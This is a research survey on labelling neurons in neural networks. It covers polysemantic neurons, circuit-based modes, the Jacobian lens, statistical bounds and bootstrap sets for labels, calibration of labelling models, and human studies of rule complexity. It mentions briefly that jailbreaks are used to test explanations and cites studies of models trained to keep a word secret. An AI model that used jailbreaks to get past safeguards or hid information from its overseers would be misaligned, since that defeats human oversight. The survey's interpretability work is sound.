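For the invented neuron, the answer would depend on how the researcher counts activations. In the version that activates at 8 on ships and 2 on everything else, a researcher who ignores activations below 5 finds a neuron with one job. A researcher who counts every activation equally finds that 30% of them are on contracts. A third who weights each activation by its strength finds that ships account for 86% of the total activation and contracts for 11%, and might call this "one main job".

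The other choice is what to count as one thing. Cammarata's example is whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one. Counting two related jobs as one would raise his 90% to about 97%, while counting every offshoot as a separate job would lower it, perhaps by a lot. He calls the figure a broad pointer and thinks little in the field depends on its exact value. But the offshoots matter to someone writing labels, because a single-concept label leaves them out.

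Other researchers have questioned the larger claim. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University describes the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, since a researcher can label a neuron correctly without knowing how it works with thousands of others.

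### Sorting firings by their role in the network

Applying Murphy and Medin's idea that explanations hold a concept together requires a way to check whether an explanation is true of the network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) cites their paper and proposes one. The method traces which earlier neurons make a neuron fire in a given text and how later neurons use its output, then groups firings that go through similar circuits into "modes". The firings in one mode can come from texts with nothing obvious in common, and texts that look alike can be split between modes.

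Tigges and colleagues applied this to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in a layer into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and for these a list of modes is the correct label.

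Most of a neuron's effect came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass through the model, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports ignoring weak activations when deciding how many functions a neuron has. In ResNet-50, however, Oikarinen and Weng found that the top 2% of activations supplied only about 10% of a neuron's effect. Whether weak activations can safely be ignored probably depends on the network.

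Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, predictions based on its description repaired 73% of the damage that this kind of repair could fix. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

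The 95% is impressive, but it is weak evidence that a description lists every mode. Suppose half the test passages activate the neuron and half are random text. If the main mode accounts for 90% of the firings, a description of that mode alone gets 90% of the first half right and nearly all of the second, or about 95% overall. For the invented neuron, "ships" would score about 80% and "ships or contracts" about 95%. The test would reveal a missing concept that causes a third of the firings, but a rare one, such as tornadoes, could easily go unnoticed.

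### Different triggers, one output

In most current language models, a neuron adds its activation, a, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, w, to the residual stream. Many different inputs can make the neuron fire, but w stays the same. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a fixed vector that the context turns on and off.

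To find out what each push does, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced earlier the same year. The lens estimates which words a pattern of numbers in the residual stream tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. It works as follows:

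1. At one layer and one token position, researchers calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream would affect the last layer, at that position and at every later one. The result is a matrix called a Jacobian.
2. They average these matrices over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J, for the layer. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to a single text.
3. They multiply a pattern h by J, rescale the result, and multiply it by U, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into a score for each token.

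The tokens with the highest scores are the lens's description of h. For a neuron's output, if we leave out the rescaling, the calculation is

scores = U·J·(a·w) = a × (U·J·w)

The activation only multiplies the scores. Suppose w has a score of 3 for "ship", 2 for "boat" and −1 for "contract". With an activation of 2, the neuron adds 6, 4 and −2. A stronger activation changes the size of these numbers but not their order. Only a negative activation reverses the order, so the neuron promotes "contract" and suppresses the other two. According to the lens, a neuron therefore promotes at most two lists of words, one for each pole.

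Each list could still mix unrelated words. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It promotes "John" when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Many earlier studies relied on automated labels of when a neuron activates, and a label of this kind for neuron 2760 doesn't mention John.

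This neuron is disjunctive in its inputs but has a single effect on the output. A label could describe it in two parts, "fires on prompts about a password cracker or the fourth Gospel; promotes 'John'". The "or" is needed to predict when the neuron fires, but not to predict its effect. The second part also suggests a single concept that could replace the list of inputs, "contexts where 'John' is a likely answer". Cammarata describes a similar case, in which the *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because his tool analyzed only the preceding text. In many of these places, the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. A researcher who labeled only the inputs might have kept adding topics to the list.

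The 1% isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's figures because Shone and Dunlap counted cases in which a neuron contributed to the output, while Cammarata counted neuron poles. A neuron can promote one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when its activation is negative, but it never promotes both at once. Even for a single pole, the 1% doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have related triggers, as the "John" neuron shows.

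The lens also makes some outputs look simpler than they are, because it describes them with single tokens, and one token can have several meanings. The program and the evangelist share only a name, and a neuron that promoted "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about loans would probably also seem to have one output. Concepts that need more than one token may not show up properly. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the lens's results are mostly too noisy to interpret. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the noise to token positions that distort the average, and their improved version discards most of those positions.

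A steering vector may not have a fixed meaning either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. At one strength, for example, it makes the model write negative responses. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

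Both results are relevant to neurons, because a neuron adds the same vector at different strengths and many neurons add their vectors at the same time. The J-lens would miss such effects because it is based on the assumption that doubling a vector's strength doubles its effect. But Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave this way, so the results show that a network can respond like this, but not that it responds like this to its own neurons. Researchers could check by setting a neuron to several activation levels and comparing what the model writes.

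### Larger models, routers and unfamiliar text

The 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues reported comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, they measured how many neurons it has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have many more neurons, so the number needed went up:

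| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures show how much a small share of difficult neurons could matter. If 2–4% of the neurons in the largest Gemma model were as hard to understand as the last group in Cammarata's estimate, about 5,700 to 11,400 of the neurons needed for a single token would have no good label. The figures don't test whether each neuron has one concept, and the group plans a separate labelling study to check Cammarata's 90%.

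The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looks less sparse if you count its shared expert, which processes every token. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but kept all the neurons in the shared expert. Counting both, inneratom-ai put the share at about 18%, or 12% if all the neurons compete in one ranking.

The router may also make neurons look more specialized than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means clustering instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. If a router sent the invented neuron only texts about ships, "ships" would describe its firings well, although the neuron would still respond to contracts if it received them. The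 group hasn't yet tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not carry over.

A bigger uncertainty is which texts the researchers used, since a neuron's apparent theme can change with the collection, as it did for BERT's neuron 221. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the same concern about Goodfire's results and asks what Goodfire's collection contained. The post argues that explanations of neurons are valuable mainly if they hold in new situations, since interpretability research is meant to reveal problems nobody has seen yet. It suggests testing the explanations on random gibberish, patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

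Goodman's emeralds are a fair comparison. If every firing of a neuron in a collection of ordinary web text fits "ships", every firing fits "ships in ordinary text, or anything in a jailbreak" equally well. The second label sounds contrived, and we have good reason to ignore such alternatives for emeralds. But our descriptions of neurons have a much shorter record of successful predictions, and people write jailbreaks to make a model behave in ways it normally doesn't.

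## Uncertain explanations: probabilities and sets of candidate labels

Researchers rarely know whether a label will hold on text they haven't tested, but they can say how strong the evidence for it is. An uncertain explanation does this with a probability, an error range or a prediction set of candidate labels. A label can be doubtful for several reasons, and these measures are useful only if they account for the ones that matter.

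### Why a label can be wrong

The simplest reason for uncertainty about a label is having too few examples. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) labelled neurons in ResNet-50 using collections of 100 to 50,000 photographs. One neuron was labelled "merchandising" or "slogan" with the smaller collections and "signage" with the larger ones.

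Even a large collection may contain few examples of a rare concept. If a concept appears in one photograph in 1,000, a collection of 10,000 has about ten examples. A neuron that fires on 90% of all photographs of the concept has a 7% chance of firing on seven or fewer of those ten. In a simulation with a concept this rare, Yan and colleagues found that the share of the concept's photographs on which the neuron fires was much harder to estimate than IoU.

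More examples from the same source don't help if the source is unusual. BERT's neuron 221 had a different theme in each collection of text. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that different collections of images led to very different explanations of the same model.

The right concept may also be missing from the list of candidate labels. Bykov and colleagues searched the categories of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, for the best label for a neuron in ResNet-18, and got "African chameleon". They then added 100 photographs with text laid over them, half of it Chinese and half in Latin script. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This neuron contributes to the network's answer "carton", so the first label hid the network's use of watermarks to recognise boxes.

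Finally, the labelling model can produce a wrong label from good evidence. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an autoencoder feature that one labeller called "third-person singular verbs" and another called the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit the first label did not activate the feature.

### How far off a score can be

Yan and colleagues treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a concept that matches a neuron rather than a network that matches human labels. Generalization theory, which limits how far a trained network's score can differ between its training data and new data, therefore also applies to labels if the list of concepts is finite and the examples are drawn independently from one source.

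Suppose a researcher measures how often a concept and a neuron agree on n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured rate is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true one. A search compares many concepts, and any of them could get a lucky score. To cover all C concepts on the list at once, we divide δ by C:

error ≤ √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

For IoU, n is the number of examples in the union, which is the denominator. The invented neuron fires on 1,000 of 100,000 passages, so the union for every label contains at least 1,000 passages. With a list of 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, every estimated IoU is within √(10.6 / 2,000), or about 0.073, of its true value.

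The search may have overestimated the winning label's IoU by that much and underestimated the best label's by as much, so the winner's true IoU is within 0.146 of the best. "Ships" (0.50) leads "contracts" (0.25) by more than 0.146, so "ships" will beat it with at least 95% probability. With 10,000 passages and 100 firings, the error for each label could be 0.23, which is too large for the bound to separate the two. Separating them takes about 34,000 passages.

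In the simulations, accuracy (the share of all examples on which label and neuron agree) was the quickest measure to estimate, but that doesn't make it a good choice. A label that fits no passage agrees with the invented neuron on 99% of passages, barely less than the 99.4% for "ships".

### Resampling the data and counting votes

The error bound covers the score of a label. To find out how easily the label itself could have been different, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates new datasets by resampling an old one:

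1. From a dataset of n examples, they draw n at random with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all. They do this 100 times.
2. They run the same labelling method on each resample and record the label it picks.
3. They count the votes. A label that wins 60 of the 100 runs gets an estimated probability of 60%.
4. They add labels to the prediction set, starting with the most frequent, until the set has at least 95 votes.

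If "dog" gets 60 votes, "wolf" 30, "fox" 7 and three other labels one each, the set is {dog, wolf, fox}, with 97 votes.

The second step works with any labelling method. Yan and colleagues tested two on three image networks: Network Dissection, which compares neurons' activations with outlines of concepts in pictures, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model that matches pictures with words. For each, they measured how often runs produced the most common label and how many labels were needed to cover 90% of the runs.

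| Network | Method | Votes for the top label | Labels needed for 90% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Network Dissection gives each neuron in all three networks a single label. A typical label for a ConvNeXt-Base neuron would change in most resamples, but the label doesn't show this.

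A stable label can still be wrong. Bykov and colleagues tested Network Dissection on the output neurons of ResNet-18, whose correct labels are known because each neuron represents one category. Network Dissection labeled 19% of them correctly, though it had to use bounding boxes instead of exact outlines of the objects. Bykov and colleagues' own method labeled 73% correctly.

The bootstrap adds relatively little running time when most of the work is computing activations, which the 100 runs can share. It added about 30% to the running time of CLIP-Dissect with 1,198 concepts, but more than doubled it with 20,000.

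### How strong the guarantee is

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. Let p be the probability that a single run picks a wrong label. If the set has 95 of 100 votes, their limit is the probability that at most four of 100 independent runs go wrong:

P(right label in the set) ≥ Σ (100 choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to 4

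This is about 0.997 if p is 1%, but only 0.44 if p is 5% and 0.02 if p is 10%. The guarantee therefore seems to weaken sharply once single runs become slightly unreliable.

In fact the limit is far too cautious on its own assumptions. If the right label is outside the set, all 95 votes inside the set went to wrong labels, so at least 95 runs must have failed. With independent runs that each fail 5% of the time, this would practically never happen. (The proof in the appendix ends with a different formula, in which p and 1 − p have changed places, but this simpler argument shows that the published limit still holds for independent runs.)

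But the runs aren't independent, because all 100 resamples come from the same dataset. Suppose 55% of a neuron's firings are on subject A and 45% are on subject B, and the labelling method picks whichever subject is more common among 20 firings. With a fresh sample, it will pick B about 25% of the time. With 100 fresh samples, the chance that it would pick B for 95 of them is effectively zero.

A researcher with one sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of getting 14 or more firings on B. If there are exactly 14, B will win about 95% of the resamples, because they are all drawn from the same unlucky sample. The prediction set may then be {B}, leaving out A. An error of this kind in one sample out of 50 is tolerable, but the formula for independent runs does not account for it.

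Faults in the source or the list are worse because resampling can't reveal them. If the only collection is Quora questions, every resample consists of Quora questions. "African chameleon" could win all 100 votes for the neuron that detects Chinese text if the list has no better entry.

The theorem rules out these cases by assuming that the list contains the one right concept and that this concept's true score is higher than every other concept's by some margin. The margin determines p. For the invented neuron, the lead of 0.25 over "contracts" makes p negligible with 100,000 passages, if no other label comes closer. But a list of 20,000 English words will contain near-synonyms, such as "ship", "vessel" and "boat", whose scores hardly differ. They will split the votes, and the set will be large even if the neuron's behaviour is clear.

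### Stable and incomplete

Assuming that a unit has one right concept causes the most trouble for polysemantic units. In resamples of the invented neuron's 100,000 passages, the lead of "ships" over "contracts" varies with a standard deviation of about 0.025. The actual lead is ten times that, so "ships" wins practically every run and the prediction set is {ships}. The label is very stable, but it leaves out the 30% of firings that are on contracts.

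Now suppose the neuron fires on 450 of 700 ship passages and 450 of 700 contract passages. Each label has an IoU of 450/1,250, or 0.36, so each scores higher in about half the resamples, and more data won't break the tie. The neuron responds to both topics, but the resulting set, {ships, contracts}, looks like doubt about which label is right.

The obvious remedy is to add combinations to the list. "Ships or contracts" has an IoU of 900/1,500, or 0.60, in the balanced case and would score highest in nearly every run. It would also beat "ships" for the original neuron, by 0.64 to 0.50. Adding every pair to a list of 1,000 concepts makes it about 500 times as long, but the error bound grows only from 0.073 to 0.092 because it depends on the logarithm of the length. The larger problem is that pairs create many more near-duplicates, such as "ships or agreements", which divide the votes among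 them.

A researcher can also limit each label to a single concept and treat a persistent tie between labels as evidence that the feature has several triggers. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) does this with an AI agent that keeps several rival labels for each feature. For each label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and scores the results on seven measures. It then revises the labels and tests them again. If labels with different meanings remain about equally well supported, the agent flags the feature as polysemantic and reports all of those labels. With a small labelling model, the whole process cost less than a cent per feature.

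One feature that the agent flagged had the rival labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies". Their average ranks over the seven measures were close, at 2.29 and 2.57, but the feature's own activations favoured the coding label. Texts that fitted the coding label activated the feature far more than their controls did (p below 0.001), while the difference for the medical label was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.064). The medical label ranked nearly as well overall because language models rated it highly on other measures. Close ranks can therefore mean that a feature has two triggers, or that it has one trigger and the other label is a plausible mistake. The activations are the better guide to which explanation is right.

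### Sets calibrated on known answers

Conformal prediction uses a collection of cases with known answers to build a set of candidate labels, instead of assuming a margin. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies it to networks that first recognise concepts in an input and then reason from them.

To build a 90% set from 99 cases with known answers, a researcher first measures how badly the right answer fits in each case. The 90th smallest of these misfits becomes the cutoff, and the set for a new case contains every candidate whose misfit is no larger. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the misfit of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

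This kind of set can also be empty. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) uses an empty set to reject an input that resembles no known category. For the neuron that detects Chinese text, an empty set would be a better answer than "African chameleon". The bootstrap can't produce one, because each run must choose a label.

Both papers apply the method to inputs, not to neurons. To use it on neuron labels, a researcher would need neurons whose correct labels are known. The labels of output neurons are known, but neurons in the middle of a network may be much harder to label. If they are, the 90% figure no longer applies to them. Even when it does apply, it is an average over all neurons, so the set for an unusually difficult neuron may be much less reliable.

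### Significance tests and error bars

A low p-value in the significance test that Bykov and colleagues use is evidence that the neuron has something to do with the concept, but only weak evidence that the label is right. "Ships" and "contracts" would both pass easily for the invented neuron, and so might "insurance", if texts about insurance mention ships more often than other texts do. A search through many concepts will also find some low p-values by chance, and Bykov and colleagues describe no correction for this. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando search for features that distinguish groups of prompts, they correct for the number of tests. They also require a minimum difference in activation, because even a trivial difference is statistically significant with enough data.

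Error bars are more informative because they show how large an effect could be. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) developed them for LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain a single prediction. These methods make many altered copies of an input, observe how the model's answer changes, and fit a weighted sum that shows how much each part of the input matters. Slack and colleagues treat the weights as unknown and calculate a range that should contain each one with 95% probability.

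They computed the ranges from 100 altered copies and checked how often these contained the weights computed from 10,000 copies. The ranges for LIME did so 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset, and those for SHAP 88% to 98%. These are good results, but the "true" weights here are those of the best weighted sum, which may itself describe the model poorly.

Slack and colleagues therefore report a separate uncertainty for the misfit between the weighted sum and the model. With more data, the uncertainty about the weights shrinks to zero, while the misfit settles at the error that no weighted sum can avoid.

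The same distinction applies to "6 × ships + 1.2 × contracts", the weighted label for the version of the invented neuron that activates at 8 on ships and 2 on other subjects. With 800 ship passages and 500 contract passages, the 95% ranges are about 6 ± 0.24 and 1.2 ± 0.09. Four times as much text would halve these margins, but no amount of text would let the weighted sum show that the neuron's activation on a ship passage is either 8 or 0, and never 6. For "ships" alone, the range around the IoU of 0.50 would also be narrow, and it would give no information about contracts.

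### How to score a stated probability

Researchers can also ask a labelling model to state its confidence in each label. These confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, labels given 80% are right 80% of the time. Calibration isn't enough, because a model that states its overall success rate as its confidence in every label is calibrated, but its scores don't separate good labels from bad ones.

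The log score measures both. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The researcher who had seen five firings on ships gave "ships only" 88% and "ships and contracts" 12%. The second was correct, so the penalty is −ln(0.12), or 2.12. It would have been 0.69 for a researcher who gave each label 50%, and infinite for one who was certain of "ships only".

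On average, the penalty is lowest for those who state what they really believe. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers to a set of research questions a confidence of 90% or more. These averaged about 98%, but only about 82% were right. If we treat each answer as a statement of exactly 98%, the average penalty is

0.82 × (−ln 0.98) + 0.18 × (−ln 0.02) ≈ 0.72

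Stating 82% every time would have given a log loss of 0.47, and stating 50% every time would have given 0.69. By this measure, the model's stated confidence was slightly worse than no confidence at all. Anthropic's model was much better calibrated on the same questions.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It also rewards honesty but is more forgiving, since the worst possible penalty is 1. They gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would score 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser.

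### Whether labelling models know when they are right

These tests use ordinary questions, and neuron labels may be harder to judge. The closest evidence comes from activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models that had learned to keep a word secret. Each oracle was given a model's activations and had to name the word, so every answer was clearly right or wrong. The oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time.

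When the researchers asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the number was useless for all four oracles. One oracle gave 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer. It worked much better to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appeared. This gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. The best method was to list the 20 possible words and calculate the probability the oracle assigned to each. This method has the same weakness as a bootstrap set, because the oracle must choose from the list even if the right word isn't on it.

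Small models are the cheapest way to label millions of features, but they may be especially bad at stating confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models can fail too. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of whether models can tell who wrote a text, five out of six leading models had confidence that was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong.

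*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It asked models to explain their own answers and to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. The ratings didn't show which answers were correct. But in the leading commercial models, explanations given with higher confidence were more helpful for predicting what the model would do on related questions. Smaller open models showed no consistent pattern. A strong labeller's stated confidence might therefore help to rank labels even if the percentages are wrong.

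Agreement between several labellers is another option. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for explanations of single predictions. If explanations from different kinds of model agree closely (a score above 0.7), the user can report them with confidence, and if agreement is low (below 0.5), a person should review the case. Applying this rule to labels would catch many errors that come from one labeller's reading of the evidence. But if every labeller sees the same five top excerpts and all five are about ships, the labellers will probably agree on "ships" even if that label is wrong.

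Whichever method produces the probability, researchers can calibrate it only if they can tell whether a label was right. For the invented neuron, it isn't clear whether "ships" should count as right, since it covers 60% of the firings. A probability is easier to calibrate when it is about something a test can settle, such as whether the neuron will fire on the next employment contract. If it has fired on six of ten so far, and the researcher began with no view about the rate, the probability is (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 58%. The researcher can test that forecast on the next contract, and use the log score over many such forecasts to judge whether the percentages are reliable.

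## How well people can use explanations with several parts

Most of the scores so far measure how well a label fits a unit, usually with a language model as the reader. A person using a label has to read it, remember it and apply it to new text. Each extra part takes time and adds another chance for error, so people won't always make the best predictions with the label that fits best.

### Simple and complex categories

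Psychologists first used simple shapes to measure how much complexity hinders learning. In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) used eight objects that were large or small, black or white, and triangles or squares. People had to learn how the objects were split into two groups of four. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but they reduce to six types if we treat the features as interchangeable.

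Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, explained why some types are harder than others. His measure, Boolean complexity, is the number of times the shortest correct rule mentions a feature. For an easy category, the black objects, we can start by listing the members in full:

(black, triangle, large) or (black, triangle, small) or (black, square, large) or (black, square, small)

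This list mentions features 12 times. Shape and size don't matter, so it can be shortened to "black", with a complexity of 1. A harder category contains black squares and white triangles of either size. Its list is just as long but can only be shortened to "(black and square) or (white and triangle)", with a complexity of 4. In the hardest type of category, changing any one feature of an object moves it to the other group. The shortest rule then has a complexity of 10, so it is only slightly shorter than the list of members a person would otherwise have to memorize.

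The six types have complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, and people found them difficult in the same order. Later experiments repeated this order, but the second type becomes harder than the next three when people can't easily see the features separately. Feldman then tested 41 types of category with pictures of amoebas. People studied the members and non-members for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each one, and they made more mistakes as complexity rose. Complexity and whether the members were the smaller or larger group together explained about half of the variation in the results. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) asked how far the result would extend beyond such categories.

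The second factor matters for labels that contain "or". Earlier researchers had found that people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules. Feldman attributes this to group size, because people learn a category more easily if its members are the smaller group. "Black and square" and "black or square" both have a complexity of 2, but the first fits one of the four combinations of colour and shape, while the second fits three. "Ships or contracts" also has a complexity of 2, but it describes a small group, only 1,300 of the invented neuron's 100,000 test passages, so the "or" itself should do little harm. Each separate trigger in a list adds one unit of complexity, while a label such as "ships in news stories, or contracts outside them" already has a complexity of 4.

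People in these experiments had to work out the rule from examples, which is closer to the labelling model's task than to that of a label's reader, who is given the rule. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, gave language models 20 examples of an invented word that stood for a numerical rule, such as "less than 5". The accuracy of the largest model, Qwen2-72B, fell from 90% to 74% as the rules grew from one operator to five. Today's models may do better. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that GPT-4 followed the simpler of two rules when the examples fitted both, and the complex one when only that rule fitted.

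### Applying a rule that is in front of you

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied people who could see the rules while answering. The rules described which foods imaginary aliens preferred or which medicines they needed. Under one rule, an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants chose a suitable food or medicine, checked a suggestion, or decided whether a change in circumstances would change the answer. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept the 52 to 70 in each who passed the practice questions and didn't seem distracted.

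| Change to the rules | Seconds added, medicines | Seconds added, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's answer | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Only the effect of new concepts was statistically significant for both food and medicines. The two effects of length were significant for one of them, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither. In pilot studies, using "and" rather than "or" to add length made no significant difference.

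A new concept in this experiment was a combination of conditions that the rules used more than once. The researchers either wrote the combination out each time or gave it a name and defined it at the top. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when it had a name. This is another argument against coining a word like "shontract" for texts about ships or contracts, since the reader has to look up the definition and then apply it. The experiment didn't test words that people already know, such as "sports field", so the result may not carry over to them.

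None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. People could look back at the rules as often as they liked, and the researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed. When the researchers asked for quick answers or set a time limit in the pilot studies, accuracy was much lower. If each extra concept in a neuron's label takes about 2 seconds to read, going from one concept to three adds a little over an hour to reading 1,000 labels. A researcher who doesn't spend that hour will probably make more mistakes.

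People took longer to answer the questions about changed circumstances than the direct ones, and they made more errors. Researchers often need to answer questions about changed circumstances when they study a neuron, such as whether it would still fire if a text mentioned no ships.

A longer explanation can also help. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. They also cite a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which participants described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from a set of independent rules than from a list in which the order of the rules mattered. This second result favours labels such as "ships or contracts", in which each part can be understood on its own, over labels with nested conditions and exceptions.

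### Checking what a rule allows

Lage and colleagues asked people about one alien at a time, but someone who relies on a label for a safety decision may need to know something about every possible case, such as that a neuron never fires on medical advice. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a problem of this kind. Each person saw a robot team in a game of capture the flag and a rule written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold at certain times. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it.

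On average, people answered correctly 45% of the time, while random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Those who knew formal logic did somewhat better. Neither the length of a rule (17 to 49 symbols) nor its nesting significantly affected accuracy. Rewriting the rules in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference either, although people preferred the English. All the rules were much longer than a typical neuron label, so the experiment can't show what happens when a label has two concepts instead of one.

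The participants tended to approve rules they should have rejected, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one plan that won. A reader of "(water or river) and not blue" could make the same mistake by finding one photograph that fits and looking no further. The researchers propose showing examples next to each rule, or asking people to choose the correct rule from several. They also looked at 25 papers that called formal rules interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people outside the research team.

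### Predicting what a neuron will do

The largest study of how well people predict neuron responses used example pictures instead of verbal labels. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image networks. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit most and least strongly, then picked which of two new pictures would activate it more. When the new pictures also came from these extremes, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

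When the researchers repeated the test on two networks with new pictures from slightly less extreme activations, such as the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply, possibly because the units responded to other concepts at those levels. Zimmermann and colleagues think this unlikely because the activations form a single peak. But two equally large bell-shaped groups with the same spread also form a single peak if their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart, so a second concept could still be present. One of the two networks was a ResNet-50, the same kind of network in which Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who had seen only that neuron's strongest pictures would have no reason to choose a dog.

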